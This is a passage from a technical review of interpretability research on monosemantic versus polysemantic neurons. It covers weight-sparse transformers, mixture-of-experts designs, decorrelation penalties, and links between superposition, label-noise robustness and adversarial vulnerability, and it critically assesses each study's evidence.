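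Elhage and colleagues took the recovery in performance as circumstantial evidence for superposition, since the loss improved once features could share neurons again. But LayerNorm may also help by keeping activations at a convenient scale. In a later note, they became more pessimistic about their rating method. They had hoped that a neuron with one meaning at high activations would usually have one meaning in general, but further experiments made this seem less likely, at least when training itself encourages clean strong activations. The rise from 35 to 60 per cent is therefore evidence that more neurons had a dominant meaning, but not that more were monosemantic.

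### Why sparse activity does not prevent sharing

Bricken and colleagues showed that cross-entropy loss can favour polysemantic neurons even when only one neuron is allowed to be active at a time. Their example used four equally common features, but features in real text are usually much rarer, which makes the loss favour polysemantic neurons even more strongly.

Suppose "dog" and "aeroplane" each occur in one input out of twenty and never together. One token follows "dog", another follows "aeroplane", and a third always follows the other eighteen inputs. The model has one neuron, which is either on or off.

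If the neuron fires only for "dog", the model predicts the dog token perfectly. When the neuron doesn't fire, the aeroplane token is correct for one in nineteen inputs, so the model gives it a probability of 1/19, and the loss is ln 19, or 2.94, each time that token appears. If the neuron fires for both features, the model gives each of the two tokens a probability of 1/2 when it fires, for a loss of ln 2, or 0.69, and predicts with certainty when it doesn't.

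The table compares the average losses. The squared-error losses are for a network with one output per feature, where each output should be 1 when its feature is present and 0 otherwise, as in many toy models.

| The neuron fires for | Cross-entropy loss | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| "Dog" only | 0.196 | 0.047 |
| "Dog" and "aeroplane" | 0.069 | 0.050 |

Sharing a neuron between features reduces the cross-entropy loss by almost two thirds but slightly increases the squared error. This is one reason Bricken and colleagues could turn to sparse autoencoders, which are trained with squared error.

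Information theory gives a general rule for such cases. If each feature has its own token and the neuron fires in a share q of inputs, the neuron lowers the cross-entropy loss by

−q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q).

A lone neuron that represents a feature found in 5 per cent of inputs lowers the loss by 0.199. Adding a second feature of the same frequency raises this reduction to 0.325, and further features would keep increasing it until the neuron fired for half of all inputs.

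Sharing a neuron between features can reduce the loss even more if the neuron can be active at different strengths. Suppose its activation a is 0 for ordinary inputs, 1 for "dog" and 2 for "aeroplane". The model can give the ordinary, dog and aeroplane tokens scores of 0, s(a − ½) and 2s(a − 1). The ordinary token then has the highest score when a is 0, the dog token when a is 1 and the aeroplane token when a is 2. With a large s, each prediction is nearly certain, so one polysemantic neuron brings the loss close to zero.

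As in the example with four features, sharing neurons helps only because they are scarce. Sparse activity is therefore more promising in a much wider layer, but a wider layer normally needs more computation.

### Training with most weights at zero

Limiting the number of connections is a different kind of sparsity. In a toy model, Jermyn and colleagues had removed connections at random before training, which made the loss much worse. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI let training choose the connections instead. They trained small transformers, most with eight layers, on Python code.

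Their procedure was:

1. Start with all the weights available and make an ordinary training step with AdamW.
2. In each weight matrix, keep the weights with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero.
3. Repeat this after every step, keeping fewer weights each time, until the model reaches its target about halfway through training.
4. Continue training with that number of nonzero weights.

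In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each training step calculated updates for all the weights, so the set of nonzero weights could still change. If an update made a zero weight large enough, that weight replaced one of the nonzero ones. The researchers generally left every neuron at least four nonzero weights to reduce the number of dead neurons. They also made activations mildly sparse, keeping only the largest quarter at each point in the network.

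A limit on connections discourages the network from spreading features over several neurons. Suppose two neurons pass on the features "dog" and "car", and each feature has its own input and output. With one feature per neuron, each neuron needs one incoming and one outgoing connection, for a total of four. If the features are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron needs both inputs and both outputs, for a total of eight. An L2 penalty is the same for both arrangements.

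However, one neuron that responds to both "dog" and "car" and connects to both outputs also needs only four connections, so the limit on connections doesn't directly favor two monosemantic neurons over this shared one. That preference has to come from the loss, since the shared neuron can't show which feature is present unless its activation differs between them. Weight sparsity is therefore better at preventing one feature from being spread over many neurons than at preventing one neuron from representing several features.

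### Circuits in sparse and dense models

To test whether sparse connections made the models easier to understand, Gao and colleagues looked for circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular task. They wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations of a piece of code. In one, it has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it.

To find a circuit, the researchers trained an on-off switch for every node in the model. A node was a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream, the list of values that each layer receives and adds to. A node that was switched off stayed fixed at its average activation. They trained the switches to keep the task loss low with as few nodes as possible. They compared circuits at a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about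 86 per cent for the correct answer, and counted the connections that remained in each.

Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same general language-modelling loss. Deleting only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

The circuit for closing a string had 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in the first feed-forward layer detected an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another activated positively for a double mark and negatively for a single mark. An attention head in a later layer used the first neuron to find the opening mark and copied the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determined the prediction. Gao and colleagues checked these nodes on the full range of training data and found that some, but not all, had only one meaning there.

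This check matters because a neuron can look monosemantic in a narrow task. In a small language model, Bricken and colleagues found a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. In a test with only English dialogue, it would have seemed to represent a single feature. The size of a circuit therefore doesn't measure how many features its neurons represent.

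In another task, the model had to decide whether a list needed one closing bracket or two. Gao and colleagues found that it detected opening brackets, averaged the result over the preceding text and compared the average with a threshold. They predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with only one bracket. The complete sparse model made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. They could also mislead the sparse model by placing unmatched brackets in a comment before the list. Successful predictions like these are stronger evidence for the explanation of the circuit than a plausible description of its nodes.

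Gao and colleagues studied three circuits by hand, each of which took a researcher about a day. These circuits came from tasks that looked simple. In more complex tasks, features were often spread over several nodes that also had other functions, though much less than in dense models. The researchers suggested that a little superposition might always be useful, or that their layers were too narrow. The layers had thousands of units, while large sparse autoencoders have millions.

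A follow-up study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined single weights instead of circuits. It covered the OpenAI coding model, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70M. A substantial share of the nonzero weights in the sparse models could be explained individually, which was not true of the dense models. This supports the claim that sparse training makes connections clearer, but a clear connection can still lead to a neuron with several meanings.

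In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that feed-forward neurons give as sparse a description of a language model's computations as the features of sparse autoencoders do, and they used the neurons directly to trace circuits. This is a reason to doubt that small circuits always require special training. Many of those neurons could still be polysemantic, because the result is about how many neurons a computation involves.

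### What sparse connections cost

Making a model sparser while keeping its total size fixed made its circuits smaller but raised its loss. When Gao and colleagues widened the layers without adding nonzero weights, circuit size and loss both improved. They could not maintain these improvements beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Longer training lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger, so a model with a lower loss was not always easier to understand.

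Sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both for training and for use. One reason is that graphics processors are designed to multiply large, regular blocks of numbers. On the H100, a common Nvidia processor, the units built for this perform about 989 trillion operations per second, and the other units only about 60 trillion. When the nonzero weights are scattered irregularly, a program must either use the slower units or mostly multiply by zero. Many neurons also stopped activating during training.

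Gao and colleagues expect better software to make sparse models more efficient, but they don't think these models will ever be as efficient as dense ones. They therefore see them mainly as research models, which might be scaled up to the ability of GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model from 2020.

### Connecting a sparse model to a dense one

A sparse model would be more useful if it could explain a dense model that people already use. Gao and colleagues tried to do this by training a sparse model together with a set of bridges to a finished dense model. At each attention and feed-forward layer, one part of a bridge converts the dense model's activations into sparse ones, and another converts them back.

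Besides minimising the usual language-modelling loss, the training aimed to make the converted activations match the real ones and to make combinations of the two models give the same predictions as the dense model. These combinations take their early layers from one model and their later layers from the other. This encourages the two models to perform the same computation at each layer, rather than only produce the same final output.

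The researchers tested the bridges on a four-layer dense model, giving it a string that began with a double quotation mark. In the sparse model, they changed the channel that represented the type of quotation mark from double to single, then used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. In a second task, they changed a channel that represented whether a line of code should end in a colon. The dense model's predictions moved in the expected direction, but less sharply.

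Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary. They chose both channels by hand, and the dense model was small. The experiments show that a meaningful change in a sparse model can sometimes be translated into a dense one, but not that the sparse model accounts for everything the dense model does.

### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model can add neurons with less extra computation. It replaces a feed-forward layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. For example, a layer with 64 experts of 1,000 neurons each has 64,000 neurons, but if it uses four experts per token, it does about as much computation as a layer with 4,000. The model still has to keep all the weights in memory.

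Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, point out that a mixture-of-experts layer is mathematically the same as one very wide layer with sparse activations. Each neuron's activation is multiplied by the router's weight for its expert, and this weight is zero for every unselected expert.

Ordinary mixture-of-experts models seem to have clearer neurons than dense models, even though they weren't designed for interpretability. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) tested this with probes, which are simple classifiers that try to detect a concept from the activations of k neurons. If a concept is spread over many neurons, a probe with k = 1 should do badly and improve as k increases. Probes on single neurons in the experts often came close to the best possible score, while those in dense models did much worse. The study covered twelve models and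 reports a stronger effect in models that used fewer experts at a time.

A probe shows that some neuron detects a given concept well, but not what else that neuron responds to in text outside the test. It also gives no information about neurons that the probe did not select. The result is good evidence that more concepts have their own neuron, but weaker evidence that most neurons have only one meaning.

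A whole expert may be harder to interpret than its individual neurons. *The Expert Strikes Back* treats each expert as a unit that can be described in words, and generates and checks such descriptions for hundreds of experts. *RouterInterp*, also from 2026, presents evidence that an expert instead specialises in a collection of separate, narrow features, and notes that attempts to find one broad subject per expert have mostly failed. Such an expert could handle chemical formulas, French verbs and football scores while each of its neurons responded to only one of them.

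### MoE-X

Yang and colleagues designed a model called MoE-X to make the neurons within its experts easier to interpret. They first studied ordinary transformers trained on records of chess games, because the board position provides a list of known features. For each board property, they found the neuron that detected it best and calculated that neuron's F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect detector and falls with missed cases and false alarms. The coverage score is the average of these F1 scores over all properties.

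Wider layers had higher scores, and widening only the feed-forward layers raised them more than enlarging the whole model. A model with 8,192 neurons per layer scored 0.53, compared with 0.45 for a model with 2,048 neurons per layer and a sparse autoencoder with 4,096 features. The total number of parameters was similar. The comparison somewhat favours the wide model because its best detector is chosen from twice as many units. The autoencoder also worked on the residual stream, while the wide model's score came from feed-forward neurons.

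Reducing the number of active neurons usually raised the coverage score too, especially in larger models, but the sparsest models were not always the best. Yang and colleagues also tried an L1 penalty but, unlike Cetin and colleagues, found that it barely reduced the number of active neurons.

MoE-X therefore uses ReLU in every expert and a router that prefers experts with few active neurons. Counting the active neurons would mean running every expert, so the router estimates the number. It assumes that an expert's incoming weights follow a normal distribution, which means that its neurons' inputs do as well. If these inputs have mean μ and standard deviation σ, an expert with D neurons should have about

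D · Φ(μ/σ)

active neurons, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For an expert with 1,000 neurons, the estimate is 500 if μ is zero and 159 if μ = −σ, so the router would choose the second case. Training also adjusts the experts' weights through this estimate, which makes the chosen experts sparser.

Only the language-modelling loss stops this rule from favouring an expert whose neurons are all inactive and which therefore contributes nothing. It's also not obvious that the expert with the fewest active neurons is the one best suited to processing the token. Nevertheless, Yang and colleagues report that MoE-X predicted text better than GPT-2 and scored higher for interpretability than methods based on sparse autoencoders.

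### Monet

In *Monet*, Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) used far more experts, 262,144 in each layer. Storing separate weights for every expert would take too much memory. They calculated that an earlier design with one neuron per expert would need 4.3 billion parameters for a million experts in a single layer.

Monet instead builds each expert from two parts. In one version, a layer stores 512 sets of incoming weights and 512 sets of outgoing weights, and it can combine any incoming set with any outgoing set, which gives 512 × 512 = 262,144 experts. Quadrupling the number of experts only doubles the number of parameters. The router chooses the two parts separately, and an expert is active when the router chooses both of its parts. In an example that Park and colleagues published with their code, between 11 and 102 experts were active for each token.

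The loss has two additional terms for routing, one that encourages the model to use all the parts about equally often and another that encourages it to choose a part for each token with high confidence.

Park and colleagues compared Monet with models that used the LLaMA design, a standard dense transformer, after training both on 100 billion tokens. The table gives average scores on eight standard tasks, without worked examples in the prompt, for the better of the two Monet versions:

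| Parameters (LLaMA and Monet) | LLaMA | Monet |
|---|---|---|
| 770 million and 850 million | 0.463 | 0.453 |
| 1.3 billion and 1.4 billion | 0.484 | 0.478 |
| 3.8 billion and 4.1 billion | 0.520 | 0.511 |

Monet was therefore slightly worse at every size, although it had a few more parameters. With five worked examples in the prompt, the gap at the largest size was 1.7 points. Replacing a model's own activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions lowered scores much more. In Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, the average score fell from 0.571 to 0.473 when the autoencoders reconstructed the feed-forward outputs, and to 0.337 when they reconstructed the residual stream.

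Park and colleagues report that groups of experts held separate areas of knowledge, and that they could remove a subject, a language or toxic text without harming general performance. For individual experts, they also show the tokens for which the router chose that expert most strongly. They labelled one expert "Chemical Compounds", and many of its examples fit the label, including hypochlorous acid and sulphur dioxide. Others come from phrases such as "Formula F1 and Formula F2" and "R3 and R4", so the expert may respond to a letter followed by a number, a pattern also found in chemical formulas.

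The individual neurons in Monet would not each have a single meaning even if every expert did. Each neuron belongs to a stored part that is used in 512 experts, and whenever that part is active, its neurons have the same activations whichever other part it is combined with. Monet therefore makes the combination of two parts the unit to interpret, and does not establish what the individual neurons represent.

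## Effects on accuracy and robustness

Many of the methods described so far make a network less accurate or increase the compute needed to run it, but these harms don't necessarily come from monosemanticity. For example, the topographic penalty of Ranka and colleagues lowered accuracy at its highest strength without making neurons more selective. Benefits may also have other causes. One group reports that networks improve when training suppresses monosemantic neurons, while two other groups report benefits from encouraging them.

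### Suppressing monosemantic neurons

Wang, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Emergence*, propose that large models perform well partly because they have fewer monosemantic neurons. (This is not the Wang who developed non-negative contrastive learning.) They switched off a neuron that responded to French in each of three Pythia language models of different sizes. The loss on French text rose less in the larger models, which they took as a hint that larger models depend less on such neurons. However, the same result would appear if larger models had more French neurons, each still monosemantic.

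To find monosemantic neurons during training, they give each activation z the score

φ = (z − z̄)² / S²,

where z̄ is the neuron's average activation so far and S² is its variance. If a neuron has an average of 1 and a variance of 4, and a picture of a cat raises it to 7, the score is 36/4 = 9. The calculation needs no labelled data and only two stored numbers per neuron.

The method then replaces the highest-scoring activations with the neuron's average, so that later layers have to get their information from other neurons. It also aims to weaken the neuron's response to cats, and this depends on how the replacement is written. In the example, later layers receive 1 instead of 7. They need a higher value to recognise the cat, so gradient descent tries to raise the 1. Training can change z but not the fixed numbers:

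| Replacement | Value passed on | Effect of training on the neuron's response |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed: 1 | 1 | Stays at 7 |
| Shifted: z − 6 | 1 | Rises, for example to 8 |
| Reversed: 8 − z | 1 | Falls, for example to 6 |

Wang and colleagues use the reversed version and treat the other two as controls. They remove the replacement step after training, so the finished network runs at its usual speed.

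### How large the gains were

The researchers fine-tuned BERT, an early language model from Google, on GLUE, a set of language tasks. They also fine-tuned Swin, an image classifier, on ImageNet, and trained ConvGRU, a small network that predicts rainfall from radar images. The basic version of the method replaced only the highest-scoring neuron in each layer it was applied to.

| Network and measure | Original | Fixed | Shifted | Reversed | Reversed, tuned |
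|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, average GLUE score | 79.6 | 79.6 | 79.8 | 80.2 | 80.5 |
| Swin, 28 million parameters, accuracy | 80.9% | 81.0% | 81.0% | 81.1% | 81.1% |
| Swin, 50 million parameters, accuracy | 83.2% | 83.4% | 83.4% | 83.4% | 83.5% |
| Swin, 88 million parameters, accuracy | 85.1% | 84.6% | 85.1% | 85.1% | 85.2% |
| ConvGRU, weighted squared error (lower is better) | 309.96 | 309.83 | 310.13 | 309.94 | 298.16 |

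Most of these gains are small. The tuned results come from a search over 25 combinations of how many neurons to suppress and how strongly, but the original networks had no such search. Two of the GLUE tasks account for most of BERT's improvement, and the baseline scores come from the original BERT paper instead of a new run. For the tuned version, Wang and colleagues report p-values of 0.02 for GLUE, 0.07 for ImageNet and 0.06 for rainfall.

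The shifted replacement is the most useful control. In the largest Swin model, an update with the reversed replacement lowered the monosemanticity score by 0.013 per cent on average, while the shifted replacement raised it by 0.044 per cent. But the shifted version came within 0.1 percentage points of the reversed version's accuracy in all three Swin models. If the gains came from having fewer monosemantic neurons, a method that strengthens such neurons should not have done almost as well. Both replacements make later layers work without an unusually active neuron, much as dropout does, which may be what improved accuracy. The GLUE results fit slightly better with the hypothesis that reducing monosemanticity helps, since the reversed version scored 0.4 points higher than the shifted one.

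The score also doesn't measure how many features a neuron represents. For a neuron that is either off or on at a fixed strength, the score when it fires is (1 − q)/q, where q is the share of inputs that activate it. A neuron that detects one feature found in 5 per cent of inputs therefore scores 19, and so does a neuron that responds to five unrelated features, each found in a separate 1 per cent of inputs.

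### Monosemanticity and model size

*Learning Towards Emergence* (Wang, Di and colleagues, 2025) tested the score on Pythia models, using labelled text to find neurons that detected particular features, such as Python code. These neurons scored much higher when their feature was present than when it was absent, and higher than random neurons did on their best-matching features. The score therefore picks up some neurons that look monosemantic by other standards, but this test doesn't rule out high scores for polysemantic neurons that rarely fire.

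They then examined 1,000 random neurons in each of six models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each neuron, they compared the scores on its best feature with the scores on all the text. The two sets of scores were more alike in larger models, possibly because neurons in those models are more specific. A neuron that detects only French legal terms does not respond to most French text, so it would look unselective in this comparison even though it has one meaning. But specificity alone would not explain why the average score on the best feature was also lower in larger models.

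Averaging over random neurons may also hide opposite trends. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* tests the prediction that, as models get larger, neurons that recur across separately trained models become more selective relative to other neurons.

Wang and colleagues also acknowledged that the reversed replacement suits fine-tuning better than pretraining, because it assumes that a high activation reflects something the network has learned. Early in training, a high activation may be a mistake. They therefore switched to a penalty and measured how often it suppressed a neuron when the neuron's best feature was absent. They report that the new version worked for pretraining Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters.

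### Encouraging monosemanticity with decorrelation

Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, dispute that monosemanticity falls with size. They used an older estimate, which multiplies a neuron's bias by the length of its incoming weights. In theory, if n features that never occur together share two dimensions, this product is

cos(2π/n) / (cos(2π/n) − 1),

which is 1/3 for three features, 0 for four and −1 for six. Lower values therefore indicate more sharing. By this estimate, the Pythia model with 410 million parameters was more monosemantic than the one with 6.9 billion, but the one with 1 billion was less monosemantic than the one with 1.4 billion. In the GPT-2 family, the models with 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters were both more monosemantic than the one with 355 million.

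This is a fair objection to a simple trend, but the estimate is doubtful because it uses a strongly negative bias as a sign of polysemanticity, and Jermyn and colleagues found negative biases in the monosemantic neurons of their toy models.

Yan and colleagues then compared models before and after direct preference optimisation (DPO). This method trains a language model on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. In three GPT-2 models, DPO raised the estimate in the early layers. Llama models have no biases, so for these they used feature decorrelation, defined as 1 minus the cosine similarity between the activations for different inputs. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Decorrelation rose as well, and they concluded that training should encourage it. They added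 a penalty to the DPO loss:

L = L_DPO + 0.0001 ‖zzᵀ − I‖².

Here zzᵀ is the correlation matrix of the activations in one block of the model, and I is the identity matrix. The penalty is zero when the activations are uncorrelated.

They tested the method on toxicity, on helping people reframe negative thoughts, and on sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, judged whether each answer met the criteria. The table shows the percentage that did:

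| Model and dataset | DPO | DPO with L1 penalty | DPO with decorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, toxicity | 44.0 | 50.0 | 56.0 |
| Llama 2 7B, reframing | 45.6 | 47.8 | 53.3 |
| Llama 2 7B, sycophancy | 11.1 | 13.3 | 22.2 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, toxicity | 30.0 | 28.0 | 43.0 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, reframing | 69.5 | 62.8 | 75.8 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, sycophancy | 68.0 | 67.0 | 74.0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, toxicity | 56.0 | 58.0 | 57.0 |
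| Llama 3 8B Instruct, reframing | 78.3 | 83.6 | 84.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, sycophancy | 13.3 | 11.1 | 17.8 |

Decorrelation beat plain DPO in all nine cases, by 7.5 points on average. However, the results depended heavily on which block received the penalty, and the best block differed between datasets, so the method has an extra setting to tune. The toxicity criteria also counted excessive hedging as a failure, so higher scores may partly reflect a greater tendency to continue the text.

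Yan and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't require monosemantic neurons. DPO can keep lowering its loss by widening the gap between preferred and rejected answers, which leads to overfitting when there are few examples. The penalty counteracts this by keeping activations varied. To check for monosemanticity, they looked at how much activations varied across neurons and which words were associated with the most prominent neurons, but they did not measure how many features each neuron responded to.

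### Two measures that can disagree

The score used by Wang and colleagues describes how unusual one neuron's activation is. Decorrelation describes how different a whole layer's activations are for two inputs. A small example, which is not from either paper, shows how far apart these can be. Suppose 20 features are equally common and each input contains exactly one of them. "Dog" and "aeroplane" can be represented in several ways:

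| Arrangement | Score when dog is present | Decorrelation of dog and aeroplane |
|---|---|---|
| A neuron for each | 19 | 1 |
| One shared neuron, same sign | 9 | 0 |
| One shared neuron, opposite signs | 10 | 2 |
| Each spread evenly over 20 neurons, at right angles | About 1 | 1 |

Decorrelation is the same whether each neuron in a layer responds to one feature or every neuron responds to every feature, because rotating all the activations together doesn't change the angles between them. It is highest for two features that share a neuron with opposite signs, although the penalty treats positive and negative correlations alike. The score does distinguish neurons that respond to one feature from neurons that respond to all of them, but it can't distinguish rarity from having a single meaning.

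The two sets of results therefore don't contradict each other. Suppressing a network's most unusual activations may improve fine-tuning slightly, and decorrelation may reduce overfitting in preference training. Neither result establishes whether monosemantic neurons help or harm a model.

### Noisy labels and small datasets

In *Beyond Interpretability*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that monosemantic features make image classifiers more robust. They trained ResNet-18 with ordinary contrastive learning and compared its features with those from two alternatives. The first was non-negative contrastive learning, which acts during training. For the second, they applied a sparse autoencoder to the finished ordinary network, keeping 256 of 2,048 values active.

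They froze each set of features and trained a simple classifier on it, after replacing a share of the training labels with random wrong ones. Even with 90 per cent noise, the task is possible. With 100 classes, a tenth of the dog pictures still have the label "dog", while each wrong label appears on only about 0.9 per cent of them. The accuracy on clean test pictures was:

| Dataset and share of wrong labels | Ordinary | Sparse autoencoder | Non-negative training |
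|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100, none | 66.8% | 66.2% | 66.7% |
| ImageNet-100, 50% | 56.4% | 59.7% | 62.3% |
| ImageNet-100, 90% | 34.4% | 45.9% | 48.1% |
| CIFAR-100, none | 54.5% | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| CIFAR-100, 90% | 35.7% | 39.1% | 44.9% |

The alternatives reduced accuracy little or not at all when the labels were clean, except that non-negative training lost 1.7 points on CIFAR-100. They improved accuracy greatly when most labels were wrong, and also improved it when Zhang and colleagues added noise to the test pictures or used sketches and stylised images instead of photographs.

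The autoencoders were applied to an ordinarily trained network, so their results are not evidence for changing how a network is trained. They suggest that rewriting the network's features in a sparser form is enough to gain some robustness. The gain could come from monosemanticity or from sparsity, since both approaches leave most values at zero. A classifier with few active inputs may be less able to memorise wrong labels even if those inputs have several meanings. A useful control would be features that are equally sparse but polysemantic.

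Zhang and colleagues looked for a more direct link in the ordinary network. For each picture, they took the most active feature and calculated what share of the pictures activating it came from a single class. Under 90 per cent label noise, this share was much higher for pictures that the classifier labelled correctly. However, the measure and the task use the same classes, so a feature that matches a class will naturally make that class easier to recognise.

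They also fine-tuned whole networks while passing the final features through a ReLU. This raised test accuracy over standard fine-tuning by 3.9 percentage points with only 10 per cent of the ImageNet-100 training pictures, and by up to 11.9 points with noisy labels. When there were few training pictures, the ReLU lowered accuracy on those pictures, so it reduced overfitting. Many restrictions on a network can reduce overfitting without making its neurons monosemantic.

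A similar problem affects their language-model experiment. They used LoRA, a method that leaves a model's weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. Adding ReLUs to this addition, which they call MonoLoRA, gave these results for Llama 2 7B Chat:

| Fine-tuning data | Measure | LoRA | MonoLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | Accuracy | 92.8% | 94.8% |
| SST-2 | Average harm score (lower is better) | 7.90 | 3.53 |
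| Dolly (following instructions) | Task score | 14.1 | 14.5 |
| Dolly | Average harm score (lower is better) | 6.12 | 6.04 |

The harm score was 4.83 before fine-tuning, so the change prevented a loss of safety on SST-2 but made almost no difference on Dolly. Zhang and colleagues found that between 37 and 46 per cent of the values inside the addition were zero, but they did not measure what the model's neurons responded to.

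### A two-feature example

To explain these results, Zhang and colleagues analysed a network that has to store two features in one number. Each feature is zero with probability 0.2 and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The task is to decide whether x₁ is larger than x₂. A monosemantic network stores x₁, and a polysemantic one stores x₁ − x₂. They judge how well the stored number separates the two classes by

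J = Δμ / (σ₀σ₁),

where Δμ is the distance between the class averages, and σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations within each class. Without label noise, J is 10.2 for the polysemantic number and 6.2 for the monosemantic one. With noise, the polysemantic number loses a larger share of its advantage. When a quarter of the labels are wrong, both values are about 2.1, and beyond that point J is higher for the monosemantic number.

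But J depends on the units. If the network stores half of x₁ − x₂, J doubles to 4.2, although the number contains the same information. So the point at which the monosemantic number overtakes the other has no bearing on how well a classifier can do.

For accuracy, however, the polysemantic number x₁ − x₂ is better in this example at every noise rate the theorem covers, if there is enough data. The correct class depends only on whether x₁ − x₂ is positive, so a threshold at zero classifies every input correctly. As long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong, the correct label remains the most common one on each side of the threshold, and a classifier with enough data can learn it. The best threshold for x₁ alone is 0.375, which gives 77 per cent accuracy.

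The theory doesn't rule out an advantage with limited data or in larger networks. In a toy model with 40 features and 20 dimensions, Zhang and colleagues found that superposition gave better accuracy on clean data but worse with 90 per cent label noise or with noisy inputs. The two-feature example doesn't explain this result.

### Adversarial examples and superposition

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis propose that superposition may be the main reason tiny changes to an input can fool a network. An attacker can make small amounts of interference add up until a negative bias no longer removes them, and can repeat this at every layer.

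A feature's capacity, C, gives a rough idea of how much an input change can affect its output. In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, if the feature's direction has length 1 and we ignore the ReLU, the most harmful input change of length δ shifts the output by δ/√C. This shift is δ for a feature with its own dimension (C = 1) and about 2.2δ if five features share each dimension equally (C = 1/5).

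Elhage and colleagues had found that vulnerability to adversarial attacks rose with the number of features per dimension, but hesitated to say how much this mattered in practice. Gorton and Lewis used a stronger attack on 30 toy models, each with 100 features and 20 hidden dimensions. They varied the amount of superposition by changing how often the features occurred. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, except for a dip where features formed antipodal pairs.

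Changing how often features occur also changes the inputs, so this test doesn't completely isolate superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that the change in inputs should work against their result, because sparser inputs activate fewer outputs and give an attacker fewer ways to influence the network. They also found about twice as much interference between features in ordinary toy models as in adversarially trained ones.

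For real networks, they had only indirect evidence. They trained sparse autoencoders on versions of ResNet-18 that others had trained against adversarial attacks of different strengths. With the same number of active values, the autoencoders reconstructed the more robust networks better. They interpreted this as a sign of less superposition and could think of no other explanation, but adversarial training might also make activations simpler in ways that don't involve overlap. Bereska and colleagues estimated that adversarial training increased the number of features in the deep layers of ResNet-18, though on a different dataset.

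Gorton and Lewis point out that they cannot control superposition directly in a real network, so they cannot test whether reducing it makes the network more robust. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also studies the link between superposition and robustness, using toy models and public datasets.

If superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial attacks, reducing it would make them harder to attack but would also reduce how many features they can represent. Gorton and Lewis suggest this tradeoff as a reason adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. By this argument, monosemantic neurons have no special advantage, because in the toy model, rotating all the features together changes which neurons represent them but leaves every overlap, and therefore every attack, unchanged.

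### Measuring the cost at equal computation

Measuring the effect on accuracy directly would require training two networks with the same data and the same amount of computation, then comparing both their accuracy and their neurons. Few of the available comparisons do all of this. Gao and colleagues' sparse models needed far more computation than dense ones, partly because of how current processors work. The SoLU models come closer, because they matched standard models with almost no extra computation. However, raters judged only strong activations, so the result shows that a neuron's main meaning can be made clearer with little extra computation, but not that the neuron can be made monosemantic with so little.

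More recent work has reached a larger scale but doesn't settle the question. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model trained on 1.2 trillion tokens with measures of interpretability built around named concepts. Training remained stable, but a loss that measures whether the concepts are independent of one another stayed low for most of the run and then rose sharply in the final third. Measuring how the design affects performance would require a conventional model trained on the same data with the same amount of computation.

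Methods applied to trained networks can avoid some of these confounding factors. Bağcı and colleagues compared their method of splitting neurons with others that separate a trained network's features. The other methods lowered classification accuracy by up to 7 percentage points, while theirs left it unchanged. The loss therefore comes from imperfect copies of the network's activations, and making units clearer doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy. But the underlying network is as polysemantic as before, so these results don't show how training a network with monosemantic neurons from the start would affect accuracy.
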